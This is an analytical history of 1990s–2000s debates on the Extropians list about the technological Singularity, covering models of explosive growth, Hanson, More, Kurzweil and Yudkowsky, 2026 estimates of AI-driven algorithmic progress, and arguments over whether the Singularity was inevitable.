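Hanson also argued that faster calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but does not necessarily make it grow faster from then on. He noted that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though the human brain ran no faster. Since then, computers had become vastly faster, but the rate of progress had not increased much.

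Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total brainpower to affect that rate, but that they could make up most of it within a few decades. Their power might eventually exceed humanity's by factors of thousands, millions and billions. He added that laboratories might then produce ideas faster than society could absorb them, making economic growth a poor measure of progress. Hanson answered that people had always had more ideas than they could use. He thought output might double every two years if computers dominated the economy and kept improving at their old rate, but he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. This was still a large concession, because an economy that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty.

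### What explosive economic growth would require

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had published a model of such growth three months before the debate. It treats growth as a market for capital, meaning anything that helps to make what people want, including machines and skills. Technology determines which investments are possible and how well they pay. Human nature determines how much people will save to fund them. People who expect to be richer later want a higher return before they give anything up now, so the return they demand is

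*r* = *p* + *a* × *g*

where *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, *g* is the growth of consumption per head, about 2%, and *a* measures their dislike of risk, about 1. This gives a return of 5%. Investors keep only a fraction *i* of what a project produces, because other people copy it or benefit in other ways. Hanson set *i* at one half, somewhat arbitrarily, which makes the total return *A* equal to 10%. The whole economy then grows at *s* × *A*, where *s* is the share of capital that people use to make more capital. Combining these relations gives

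*A* = (*p* − *a* × *n*) / (*i* − *a* × *s*)

where *n* is population growth, then about 1.4%. With Hanson's estimate for 1995 that *s* was 34%, the formula gives 1.6% divided by 0.16, or 10% again, and total growth of 3.4% a year. If *s* rises towards 50%, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and possible growth has no upper limit. At 45%, for example, total growth would already be about 14% a year.

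The economy therefore has two modes. In the familiar slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to save more. In the fast mode, saving is near its limit and better technology can greatly raise the growth rate. Hanson estimated *s* as a share of *i* at 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If that trend continued, the share would approach 100% in about 2150, so he thought rapid growth was possible in roughly a century and a half even if no single invention caused it. The extrapolation uses only four dates, and the 1750 estimate uses data from only two countries.

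Hanson thought one new technology could bring the fast mode sooner only if it raised the return on the worst investment that anyone makes, so it would need uses almost everywhere. Making a moderate number of projects much more profitable might not affect growth at all. Investors race to start a promising project before their rivals, and they begin as soon as it pays the market rate, which uses up the extra profit they could have made by waiting. Production also needs land, energy, trained people, legal decisions and regulatory approval, any of which can be a bottleneck. Even if generating electricity cost nothing, consumers would still pay for delivery, which Hanson said already made up most of the price. He also required that investment on balance benefit people other than the investors, and that population growth not double.

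Hanson challenged enthusiasts to explain in standard economic terms why their favourite technology would meet these conditions. An AI that could do any job a person can do comes closer to meeting them than anything else discussed on the list, because almost every investment uses human skill. But it fits the model's assumptions poorly, because Hanson held human preferences fixed and allowed for only modest population growth, while companies could copy machine workers as quickly as they could build hardware. In his comment on Vinge, he accepted that uploads would remove the biological limits on how fast human-like workers can multiply, and expected spurts of growth as a result.

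### More's Surge

More accepted that people would build human-level AI, but in the comment that predicted a "Surge", he questioned whether superintelligence would follow almost automatically, and whether it would then transform the world in hours or weeks. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves much smarter. An AI might think faster than any one researcher, he argued, but a research community can also gain speed by dividing up the work, and faster thinking would achieve little without better ideas about intelligence. Chislenko similarly wrote that if programmers can model a small insect now, a millionfold gain in memory and speed will give them "a lot of very fast insects".

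This comparison with cognitive scientists is the weakest part of More's case. A scientist who learns something new about the brain still cannot rewrite their own brain, whereas a seed AI could edit its own program, test the result and copy what worked. More would need to show that useful edits are hard to find. In his comment, he accepted that a superintelligence should find the next step easier than humans found the first, and objected only to the claim that the first step would be quick.

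Max More had better evidence that the world outside the machine would slow progress. He argued that a superfast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything physical, it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies working at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades, but measurable gains in productivity had appeared only in the previous few years, as firms reorganised their work around them. He thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would hardly affect the overall pace of development, but that millions working together would bring swift improvements. Major advances in intelligence, in his view, might take years, decades or even centuries.

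Max More made an exception to his forecast of gradual change in case advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived first. A machine that could build whatever it needed would depend much less on suppliers and investors. His forecast therefore rests partly on the order in which these technologies arrive, which he did not try to predict.

### Positive feedback

Sullivan thought the feedback Yudkowsky described was already at work. An engineer uses one generation of chips to lay out and simulate a faster generation, then uses that one to design the next. He doubted that anybody could have built the chips of 1998 in two years without their predecessors. He considered existing companies a form of superintelligence, and thought linking people's brains directly would make such groups more efficient without changing the basic process. He expected computers to take over more of the design work, but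 saw no reason for growth to become "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

His example shows that machines can help to improve machines for decades without a runaway. It is less useful for predicting what happens once people leave the process. If people do half the work of designing a chip and computers do the rest, even infinitely fast computers would only halve the time. If computers did all the work, the design process could run at their speed, although factories and experiments might still hold them to a human pace.

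Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson relied on this difference. He wrote that once AIs or enhanced people can affect the speed of progress, "you are no longer dealing with the _human_ progress curve", and the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. He said that anyone who studied positive feedback, from biologists working on sexual selection to marketers of competing technical standards, would agree that it speeds things up vastly and pushes them to extremes.

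Positive feedback alone does not determine how fast intelligence would improve, however. Compound interest also involves positive feedback, and it gives the steady growth of *k* = 2. Yudkowsky's own examples also reach limits. Sexual selection lengthens a peacock's tail until the harm to the bird outweighs the advantage, and a winning standard stops spreading once everyone uses it. To predict a runaway, he needed to know how strong the feedback was and how far it could go.

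Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what progress in AI consists of. Hanson thought Yudkowsky relied on a few "big wins", and he took the history of AI as evidence that progress comes from many small insights that take years to accumulate. John Clark, another subscriber, asked what would happen if people needed a billion small insights but machines began finding them at an astronomical rate. Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why the rate should rise so much. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of self-improvement again online in 2008.

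In his comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky described a slow stage, in which better technology and better minds improve each other for perhaps a generation, and a fast stage, in which a seed AI rewrites itself, possibly within a fraction of a second. On the list he wrote that with a computer as powerful as the human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. With a substantial part of the 1998 internet as his hardware, he thought he would need about ten years. These estimates expressed his personal confidence, and he offered no measurements to support them.

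### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) on long historical trends. In his view, evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so progress in each is exponential. Each method eventually runs into limits, but another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He calculated that the computing speed a fixed sum could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, so the rate of exponential growth was itself growing. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

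He explained the shortening doubling times by arguing that people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Unlike Yudkowsky's account, this needs no machine that redesigns itself. The mathematics also differs. In Kurzweil's kind of growth, successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼. That series has no finite total, so computing power becomes enormous but never reaches infinity on a particular date. The trend also requires spending on computers to keep growing, and that spending cannot grow faster than the whole economy forever.

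Three years earlier, Chislenko had given a reason to distrust such curves. Futurists had plotted the growth of population, then of energy use, then of space travel, and had turned to computer memory and speed only after each of these had slowed. He suggested that people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. He and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Kurzweil answered that new methods replace exhausted ones. Kurzweil's record for computing covers several such changes, which makes it stronger evidence than a single curve, but it does not guarantee that the next method will arrive in time.

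In February 2002, Kurzweil's website published a dialogue on the subject between Kurzweil and More. More distinguished three kinds of Singularity: a point beyond which prediction fails, an event in which superintelligent AIs take control, and a surge into a posthuman era. He still preferred the surge, which he had offered in 1998 as an alternative to the Singularity but now treated as one version of it. He also worried about "passive singularitarians" who would just wait for the event. Kurzweil's growth never becomes infinite, and More's surge could still be very fast by historical standards, so by then they disagreed more about how steep the curve would be than about its shape.

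### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, replace hardware speed with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train an AI to a given level. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. AI systems help to find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems. Cunningham and his co-authors use the term "total elasticity" for how much the pace of discovery rises, through all such routes, when efficiency rises by 1%. If the pace rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates without any additional people or computers. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is steady, and if it rises by less, progress gradually slows.

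These three cases match the earlier table. If the total elasticity is *E*, then *k* equals 2 to the power 2 − *E*, a formula derived for this report. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to *k* = 2, and Yudkowsky's illustration assumes an elasticity of 2. In this model, an intelligence explosion follows only if the elasticity stays above 1, whereas Good had thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

The paper makes a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. By its figures, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the paper assumes that 1% more research effort yields about 1% more efficiency in the long run. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.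 The estimated gain since coding agents appeared is about 9%. At that rate, if existing algorithms made new ones neither easier nor harder to find, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last, equivalent to a *k* of about 2.7.

The 15% threshold could be too high or too low. It relies on a study in which efficiency tripled each year, but another estimate, for the whole training process, puts the annual gain at tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of it yields less and the threshold rises.

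The productivity figure is also uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a gain of about 4 times. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Engineers can merge more code without making eight times as many discoveries, and people may misjudge their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues consider the size of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

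More's argument about experiments has also gained some support. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experimental work rather than final training runs. If better AI researchers need more experiments to be useful, a shortage of computing power could slow them down. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power have been inconclusive.

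Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose that training an AI involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Some algorithms are also close to a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Fast early progress would therefore be poor evidence that rapid self-improvement would continue for long.

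AI might even become much better at improving algorithms while most other work changes slowly, which would be close to the surge that More described. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

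Money can also speed up self-improvement, though More had listed it among the things that would slow it down. A company with a better AI can earn more or attract more investment, then buy more computers to help train the next one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside AI companies, whose revenues have roughly tripled each year, although outside investors still provide most of the money they spend.

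## The argument that the Singularity could not be avoided

Whether the Singularity had to happen was a separate question from how fast it would happen, because people might prevent a fast takeoff before it began or be unable to stop a slow one. On 5 April 1999, Yudkowsky announced the Singularitarians list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". Two days later, Lyle Burkhead, who had recently published a website attacking the wilder hopes for nanotechnology, asked the Extropians list whether the Singularity would happen regardless of what any particular person did. If so, he saw no reason to spend time and money on it, and thought he should work on things that might not happen without him.

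### Four meanings of "inevitable"

A poster who signed himself only "Dan" replied that humanity could obviously destroy itself with nuclear weapons, but that a Singularity "somehow, someway", perhaps involving another species, was "Totally inevitable". This is close to claiming that the laws of nature make a Singularity certain somewhere, given enough planets and time. Jason Spencer accepted that for the universe as a whole, but not for Earth. He thought a Singularity was highly likely, which he considered very different from inevitable. He also asked whether Burkhead suspected that the group's own ideas had numbed its members into seeing the event as certain.

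Yudkowsky had sounded more certain the year before. In his comment on Vinge's essay, he asked whether the Singularity would happen, whether people could avoid it and what life would be like afterwards. He answered "Yes", "No" and "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He wrote that every intelligent species passes through savagery, civilisation and science into Singularity, unless something such as nuclear war wipes it out first. He called this a fact, but remarked that English has no word for "informed guess". The pattern has no known examples, because nobody has observed another intelligent species and humanity has not had a Singularity.

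In April 1999, Yudkowsky told Burkhead that the Singularity was "Absolutely contingent", since grey goo might still consume the planet. But he thought that it would eventually occur if anyone survived, and that if it didn't occur, somebody would eventually blow up the planet. "There are no realistic stable states except those two," he wrote. In both 1998 and 1999 he held that the Singularity was certain unless humanity was destroyed first, though his two answers sound like opposites.

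Dan Clemmensen, possibly the same Dan, thought the Singularity was inevitable but its timing could change. He wanted to bring it forward because it would do little for people who died before it arrived. He also thought humanity was probably in a race between the Singularity and some catastrophe, such as a war, a plague or a comet. This second reason undermines his claim of inevitability, because it implies that a catastrophe could prevent the Singularity.

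Vinge claimed in his 1993 essay that if the Singularity can happen, nobody will be able to prevent it. Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a dialogue published on his website. He considered it "essentially impossible" to halt scientific and technological progress because modern civilisation is so deeply committed to it. On the same question, Max More replied, "I do not see it as inevitable." He expected a gradual form of Singularity, but only after a great deal of work and some luck.

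| What "inevitable" means | Who held it | What people could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Physically certain, somewhere in the universe | "Dan" | Nothing about the universe as a whole |
| Certain unless civilisation is destroyed | Yudkowsky | Whether humanity survives long enough |
| Certain in outcome but not in date | Clemmensen | How soon it comes, and who lives to see it |
| Beyond anyone's power to prevent | Vinge (if it is technically possible), Kurzweil | Possibly what kind of Singularity it is |

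Burkhead's reason for doing nothing therefore holds only under the first meaning. Even then it may fail, because a forecast may already include the work that people will do. Anyone can safely predict next year's wheat harvest, but only because farmers will plant the wheat. Burkhead could still have replied that enough other people would do the work without him, which is a reason for one person to stay out but not for everybody.

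Sandberg had given another answer in August 1997. He contrasted passive optimists, who relax because things will get better, with dynamic optimists, who think they can make things better. He suggested presenting the kind of Singularity as something people can determine. A small elite with nanotechnology might leave everyone else behind, all minds might merge into one, or many new kinds of beings might appear. Events might also just happen because nobody tried to control them. He wrote that individual choices would make each outcome more or less likely. Clemmensen doubted that anyone could influence events, but he thought that if they could, doing so would be "the last and most important job for humanity".

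### The premises

Yudkowsky and Vinge did not set out the argument for inevitability step by step. Put together from their posts and essays, it needs four premises:

1. Technology keeps improving until superhuman intelligence is possible.
2. Many routes lead there, so a failure on one of them does not matter.
3. Competition defeats any attempt to ban the work.
4. No civilisation can remain for long in a middle state, with advanced technology but without either a Singularity or its own destruction.

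The first two premises would make the Singularity possible, and the others would prevent people from declining it. Yudkowsky sometimes failed to separate possibility from inevitability. In September 1998 he claimed that he could build a superhuman AI with a large part of the existing internet, and then wrote, as Finney and colleagues record, "We passed the point of no return in 1996." But his estimate, even if correct, shows only that people had enough computers to produce a Singularity, and they could still have decided against it.

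### Whether technology would get there

Chislenko's warning that forecasters favour whichever trend is about to peak also applies to the first premise. He thought that projecting a trend without analysing its causes was "just a mental exercise". More memory or speed sometimes solves a problem completely, sometimes keeps producing larger gains and sometimes stops helping, as he believed it had with weather forecasts. Vinge agreed that people concentrate on trends near their peak, but answered that computer hardware still deserved special attention because powerful computation was plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence. His answer explains why hardware would matter if it kept improving, but gives no reason to expect that it will.

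Sandberg described how a trend might end without reaching any physical limit. Moore's law seemed to require components on the scale of single molecules by about 2020. If engineers could not make them until 2030, chip companies might lower their expectations in the meantime and programmers might learn to use existing machines better, or the industry might turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel. By 2030, the industry might have changed so that the new components mattered much less. Chip makers did later turn to parallel processing, which supports part of his forecast but also shows the industry working around an obstacle.

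Kurzweil thought little could interrupt progress. He wrote to More that two world wars, the Cold War and many economic and social upheavals had not made "the slightest dent" in the underlying trends. He compared legal and ethical restrictions to stones in a river, with progress flowing around them. But governments use new technology to fight wars and often pay for its development, so wars are poor evidence of what would happen if people tried to stop progress. More was worried about a culture that turned against change in the name of stability, and Kurzweil's examples do not cover that case.

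Vinge's own ranking of September 1998 was the most awkward evidence against the first premise, since it put "no Singularity", caused by unmanageable software, in second place. In his reply to More, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why it had always been obvious that machines would never match people. They might cite what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If so, each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. If a machine a thousand times as powerful as today's gained ten units of effectiveness, one a million times as powerful would gain only twenty. Hardware could then improve exponentially for decades while software improved slowly and at a constant rate, and every attempt to build more ambitious software would end in expensive failure.

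Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had not defined the effectiveness of software. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers went on treating their work as engineering, with every step fixed in advance. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, and the most powerful systems began to look more like animals than machines after ten or fifteen years, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. He expected people to accept such systems even where lives depended on them, as people had long depended on animals. He named two other signs of an approaching Singularity: lasting unemployment caused by technology, and an end to the shortage of scientists and engineers at leading research organisations.

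Developers today train the most capable AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing their rules, and often cannot predict exactly what a system will do. This approach is much closer to the biological methods Vinge had in mind than to conventional software engineering. It counts against Murphy's Counterpoint, though it does not show that improvement will continue until machines surpass people at everything.

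Vinge's ranking is more consistent with his 1993 essay than it may seem. The essay claimed only that nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was technically possible, and in 1998 he thought there was a serious chance that it was not. Readers who took the essay to mean that the Singularity would happen overlooked that condition.

### How much the many routes help

Supporters could answer that software was only one obstacle on one route. John Clark wrote on the list that besides AI there was nanotechnology and perhaps quantum computing, "and you only need one path to go somewhere". Yudkowsky wrote in his 1998 comment that AI programmers could cheat by copying methods from DNA, observing how brains develop or even building an AI out of human neurons. If ordinary people still failed, enhanced people might succeed. Bostrom expected either superintelligence or nanotechnology to lead fairly soon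 to the other. If the software problem proved very hard, he thought uploads might become the first superintelligences. Vinge saw a special advantage in uploading because it avoids most people's arguments that machines can never think, although a faster copy of a human mind would be only weakly superhuman.

The number of routes to the Singularity matters less than whether they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are four, each with an even chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 15 in 16, or about 94%. If they succeed or fail together because all four depend on solving the same problem, the probability is still 50%. Vinge's fear about software would affect AI, intelligent networks and uploading together, since each needs an enormous and reliable software system. It would affect biological improvement of the brain much less.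 Those who relied on the number of routes needed to show that the routes faced different obstacles, not just list more technologies.

Long lists also made the argument hard to criticise, which is why Hanson had tried to keep the discussion to one concept. When someone found a weakness in the case for AI, the conversation could move on to nanotechnology before anybody had worked out how serious the weakness was.

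### Whether anyone could hold back

The third premise came from Vinge's 1993 essay. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yudkowsky also relied on competition in his 1998 comment. He allowed that one species in a thousand might be able to live for a long time on the edge of a Singularity, but not humans, because they were "a conventional, socially competitive race". He thought any deliberate attempt to become the exception would make extinction more likely.

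The argument follows the logic of an arms race. Each side would prefer that nobody had the dangerous technology, but the worst outcome for it is to be the only side without it. A side that cannot check what its rivals are doing therefore develops the technology itself. This conclusion depends on the technology giving a large advantage, on cheating being hard to detect, and on no authority being strong enough to punish cheats. Vinge asserted that the advantage was large but did not examine the other two conditions.

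Sandberg noted in his comment that the United States could not impose worldwide control over the development of nuclear weapons, as Vinge's argument would predict, but that the nuclear powers eventually managed to discourage their spread. Competition therefore ruled out complete prevention but still allowed some delay. For someone who thinks the Singularity is certain, only its date is at stake, but someone who hopes for a safer outcome may value the extra years highly.

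Competition may also lead to destruction instead of the Singularity. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge imagined two countries with military programs to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology, the race gets shorter, and in its final hours both sides take very large risks. Vinge thought this might be an extinction event. If so, competition makes both the Singularity and destruction more likely, and premise three does not establish which will come first.

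### Whether a middle state could last

Yudkowsky's claim that only extinction and the Singularity were stable depended on the fourth premise, which his April 1999 post did not argue for. David Brin, in his comment on Vinge, had already listed a third possibility, that humanity might retreat into a more traditional society that discouraged extravagant exploration. Brin pointed out that most human cultures, unlike the modern West, had actively suppressed individualism and the questioning of authority, because these threatened the stability on which rulers depended.

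Vinge took the possibility seriously and compared it to the golden age predicted by the biologist Gunther Stent, in which progress would level off. He expected such a world to have ups and downs, including partial destruction and fallen civilisations, and joked about 10,000 years of old software. In his fiction, he had described a region of the galaxy where people still make useful inventions, but technology stops improving after a few centuries and people remember the twentieth century's hopes as failed dreams.

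Sandberg's comment gives a reason to doubt that a retreat would last. Some techniques, such as Roman concrete, had disappeared when their civilisations collapsed, but useful knowledge had mostly survived and grown over several thousand years. He thought even a global disaster would cause only a temporary loss, unless it profoundly changed how societies work and develop. A civilisation that retreated could therefore face the same choice again, and would have to refuse every time.

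The instability of the middle state does not make the Singularity likely, which limits how much it helps Yudkowsky's argument. If each year has a constant probability *p* of a Singularity and *q* of complete destruction, the chance that neither has happened after *n* years is (1 − *p* − *q*)ⁿ. This approaches zero as *n* grows, so the middle state cannot last in this simple model. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of surviving a century and about a 0.05% chance of surviving five centuries. But the chance that it ends in a Singularity is *p*/(*p* + *q*), which is two in three with these values and one in three if they are swapped.

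The argument also depends on the yearly chances not falling too quickly. If the combined 1.5% fell by a fiftieth of its value each year, as institutions learned to manage both dangers, the chance that neither event ever happened would be 47%. These percentages are all invented for illustration. Yudkowsky had to assume that the danger would not shrink fast enough to leave such a chance. A society like the one Brin described would exist largely to reduce the danger.

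### Burkhead and the genies

Burkhead's website, *Geniebusters*, rejected the Singularity on different grounds. He posted its central argument to the list on 13 April 1999. Burkhead imagined ordering the head of Exxon to build a pipeline from his back yard to the Saudi oil fields within five years, and the company dropping everything else to obey. This is obviously absurd. He then imagined an Exxon whose employees were as small as mites or molecular machines but had the same abilities. He asked why a tiny Exxon would take his orders when the real one would not.

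Burkhead defined a "Genie" as an entity with at least human intelligence that works for free, and argued that Drexler's sudden breakthrough in nanotechnology required Genies. He reasoned that robots could never build a skyscraper for free, because someone must do the work of programming a robot that needs instructions, and a robot that needs none is an agent and will want payment. Without Genies, he concluded, nanotechnology would develop from existing industry in laborious steps over several decades.

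Yudkowsky had called the site a straw man on 12 April, the day before Burkhead posted this extract. Burkhead answered that he was quoting Drexler's own statements, which Drexler had never withdrawn. The argument resumed seven months later, when M. E. Smith praised the essay and compared free manufacturing with the old promise of nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter". Another subscriber recalled that people who knew the semiconductor industry well had repeatedly and wrongly predicted that its progress was about to stall, and he thought outsiders were even less likely to judge correctly.

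Burkhead's choice between programmed machines and paid ones leaves out a possibility that Bostrom had described in his 1998 comment, that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. Bostrom thought a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches was implausible only because nobody would want to build it. People expect wages because they have their own needs and purposes. A machine could make its own decisions about how to build a pipeline with building it as its only purpose. Giving it exactly that purpose might be very hard, but that difficulty is technical, and Burkhead had claimed his point was purely logical.

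Even if he was right about payment, that would not prevent the Singularity, because machines more intelligent than people could transform the world while charging for their services. His essay is more useful as an argument against the idea that nanotechnology would suddenly make everything free.

Burkhead, too, expected a century of great change. Clark accused him of inconsistency for denying that there would be a Singularity and then predicting both an escape from ageing for some people and perhaps the greatest extinction in 200 million years. Burkhead answered that engineered cells, made with materials such as carbon nanotubes and supplied with better sources of energy, would gradually push natural cells into a minor place in the ecosystem. He granted that the disagreement was partly about words. He expected species and companies to go on competing and dying out, so he saw momentous change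 "within an unchanging framework" and no break in the curve. But continuous change can still be very fast, and its continuity would matter little to people who lost their place in the ecosystem.

### The charge of religious thinking

Several contributors thought belief in the Singularity resembled a faith. Brin placed it in a long tradition of bright people who expected knowledge and skill to raise humanity to a new level of existence. His examples were Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power, space colonies and the enthusiasm for encrypting every message on the internet. He wrote that such beliefs often came with contempt for ordinary society and the hope of salvation outside it. Yet he thought a Singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom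 could save humanity, which explains why such growth is desirable but doesn't show that it is likely.

Sandberg worried that people who saw the Singularity as all-powerful and inevitable tended to feel helpless. Broderick quoted him as saying that the most dangerous version of the idea was a Singularity that carries people into an unknowable state, because it was so easy to treat as destiny. In 2002 More expressed the same worry about people he called "Passive Singularitarians". He feared that they would treat the Singularity as a form of salvation that relieved them of responsibility, especially if they thought it would arrive on a particular date through the work of others. He already knew supporters of longer life who did not seem to exercise or eat well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. Yudkowsky's language added to the problem, since his 1998 comment had listed "Techno-Rapture"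 and "Final Dawn" among the names for the final stage.

Broderick regretted that the dates predicted for the Singularity fell so close to those predicted by the superstitious, but he replied that science was promising to deliver what religions had only preached. Kurzweil suggested to More that people might have an inclination towards salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", in which case religion had hijacked the idea from the Singularity rather than the other way round. He did not explain how such an inclination could have arisen. Natural selection can favour a habit that helped people in the past, but not one useful only for an event that has never happened.

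Vinge replied more carefully. He admitted to "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment, and so thought he should examine its conclusions closely. He noticed that Yudkowsky called the Singularity both good and almost inevitable, a combination found in many successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true. But he added that sometimes both are true, so people had to compare their scenarios with what happened. Vinge was right to treat the resemblance to religion as a reason to check the premises. It explains why people might accept weak arguments, but it does not make any of the premises false.

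Singularitarians also had an answer to the charge of passivity. *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of what the group stood for, included working for the Singularity in its definition of a Singularitarian, so anyone who was passive did not qualify.

### Who or what makes the future happen

In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), the political theorist Apolline Taillandier studied the same disagreement as part of the history of liberalism. She read mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She found three kinds of posthuman future, each based on a different idea of what drives history: the unlimited freedom of individuals who remake themselves (which she calls Promethean), the market's ability to organise knowledge (spontaneous), and the rational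 adding up of individual interests over the long term (scalar).

Her distinction helps explain why inevitability could appeal to a movement that valued individual freedom so highly. Change that comes from a market results from countless separate decisions, and no person or government directs it. Vinge's competition argument is about change of this kind. Many extropians already believed that governments could not plan an economy successfully, so they may have readily believed that governments could not stop a technology either. More's insistence on hard work and personal responsibility is closer to her picture of individuals who remake themselves. Yudkowsky combined the two ideas in a single comment, which described the Singularity as the fate of every surviving species but also declared, "The Singularity is when we make it."

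By June 2002, Yudkowsky had turned against the version of the argument that left out individual actors. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had suggested on the SL4 list that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that Kurzweil "believes in the inevitability of his curves, not in activism". According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil took any proposal to improve the chances of a good outcome as an admission that the outcome might otherwise be bad, and argued against it. Yudkowsky also recalled asking him why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course.

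This account was hostile and based partly on private conversations. Four months earlier, Kurzweil had told More that he shared More's antipathy to passivity, and that technology could go wrong with "profoundly disturbing consequences". Someone can consistently believe that nobody can stop a process and that people can still influence how it turns out. But Kurzweil gave More only the general advice that people needed to keep their eye on "the ethical ball". Yudkowsky wanted Kurzweil to urge students into relevant professions, or to put some of his own money into research on modelling the brain.

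## The proposal to reach the Singularity as soon as possible

Yudkowsky criticised Kurzweil for lacking a plan of action, and by then had spent several years working on a plan himself. He wanted people to build a seed AI as quickly as they could, and in July 2000 he helped to found an organisation to do so. *The Singularitarian Principles* described the people he hoped would join him. He tried to write each principle as a strict test that would apply even to a Singularitarian AI, but only four met that standard, and he kept the rest as descriptions. He said that none of them were articles of faith, and that people decided for themselves whether to be Singularitarians.

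### Deaths, deadlines and the race with nanotechnology

The simplest argument for haste is that people are dying. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, put the worldwide death rate at 150,000 a day and expected a successful Singularity to stop these deaths. At that rate, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths.

This argument supports haste only if hurrying adds little danger. About six billion people were alive in 2000, and roughly 0.9% of them, or 54 million, died that year. If a year of extra precautions made the Singularity one percentage point less likely to kill everyone, it would save 60 million lives on average, slightly more than would be lost during the delay. Yudkowsky did not make this comparison. He believed that delay would increase the danger, because somebody would develop molecular nanotechnology in the meantime.

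In January 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list in *Major Technologies* (1999) to expect a "major storm within the next 15 years". He thought the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He expected that someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo, or that the mere threat of nanotechnology would provoke a nuclear war. He suggested that nanotechnology researchers should work in threes, take the best available truth tests and, ideally, keep their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. But he put most of his hope in a "quick kill", an AI project that finished before the storm. Two months later, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He thought realistic dates were 2020 for a seed AI and before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology. His earliest dates were 2006 for the AI and 2003 for the war, so the war came first on either estimate.

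In The Plan, Yudkowsky made such guesses systematically. For each technology on his list, he estimated when it would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived to speed it up. He called this "Current Rate No Singularity" time.

| Technology | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) |
| Adults re-engineered to think more rationally | 2015 |
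| AI | 2020 |
| Devices linking brains to computers | 2020 |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

AI had to gain ten years on nanotechnology, and uploading had to gain thirty. Yudkowsky thought that money and programmers could accelerate AI fairly easily, since it needed little except software and computers, but that nobody could accelerate uploading enough. He therefore saw no point in being particular about the kind of Singularity. He thought even someone who preferred uploading would be wrong to sabotage AI projects, because the fighting would delay both technologies and make war more likely.

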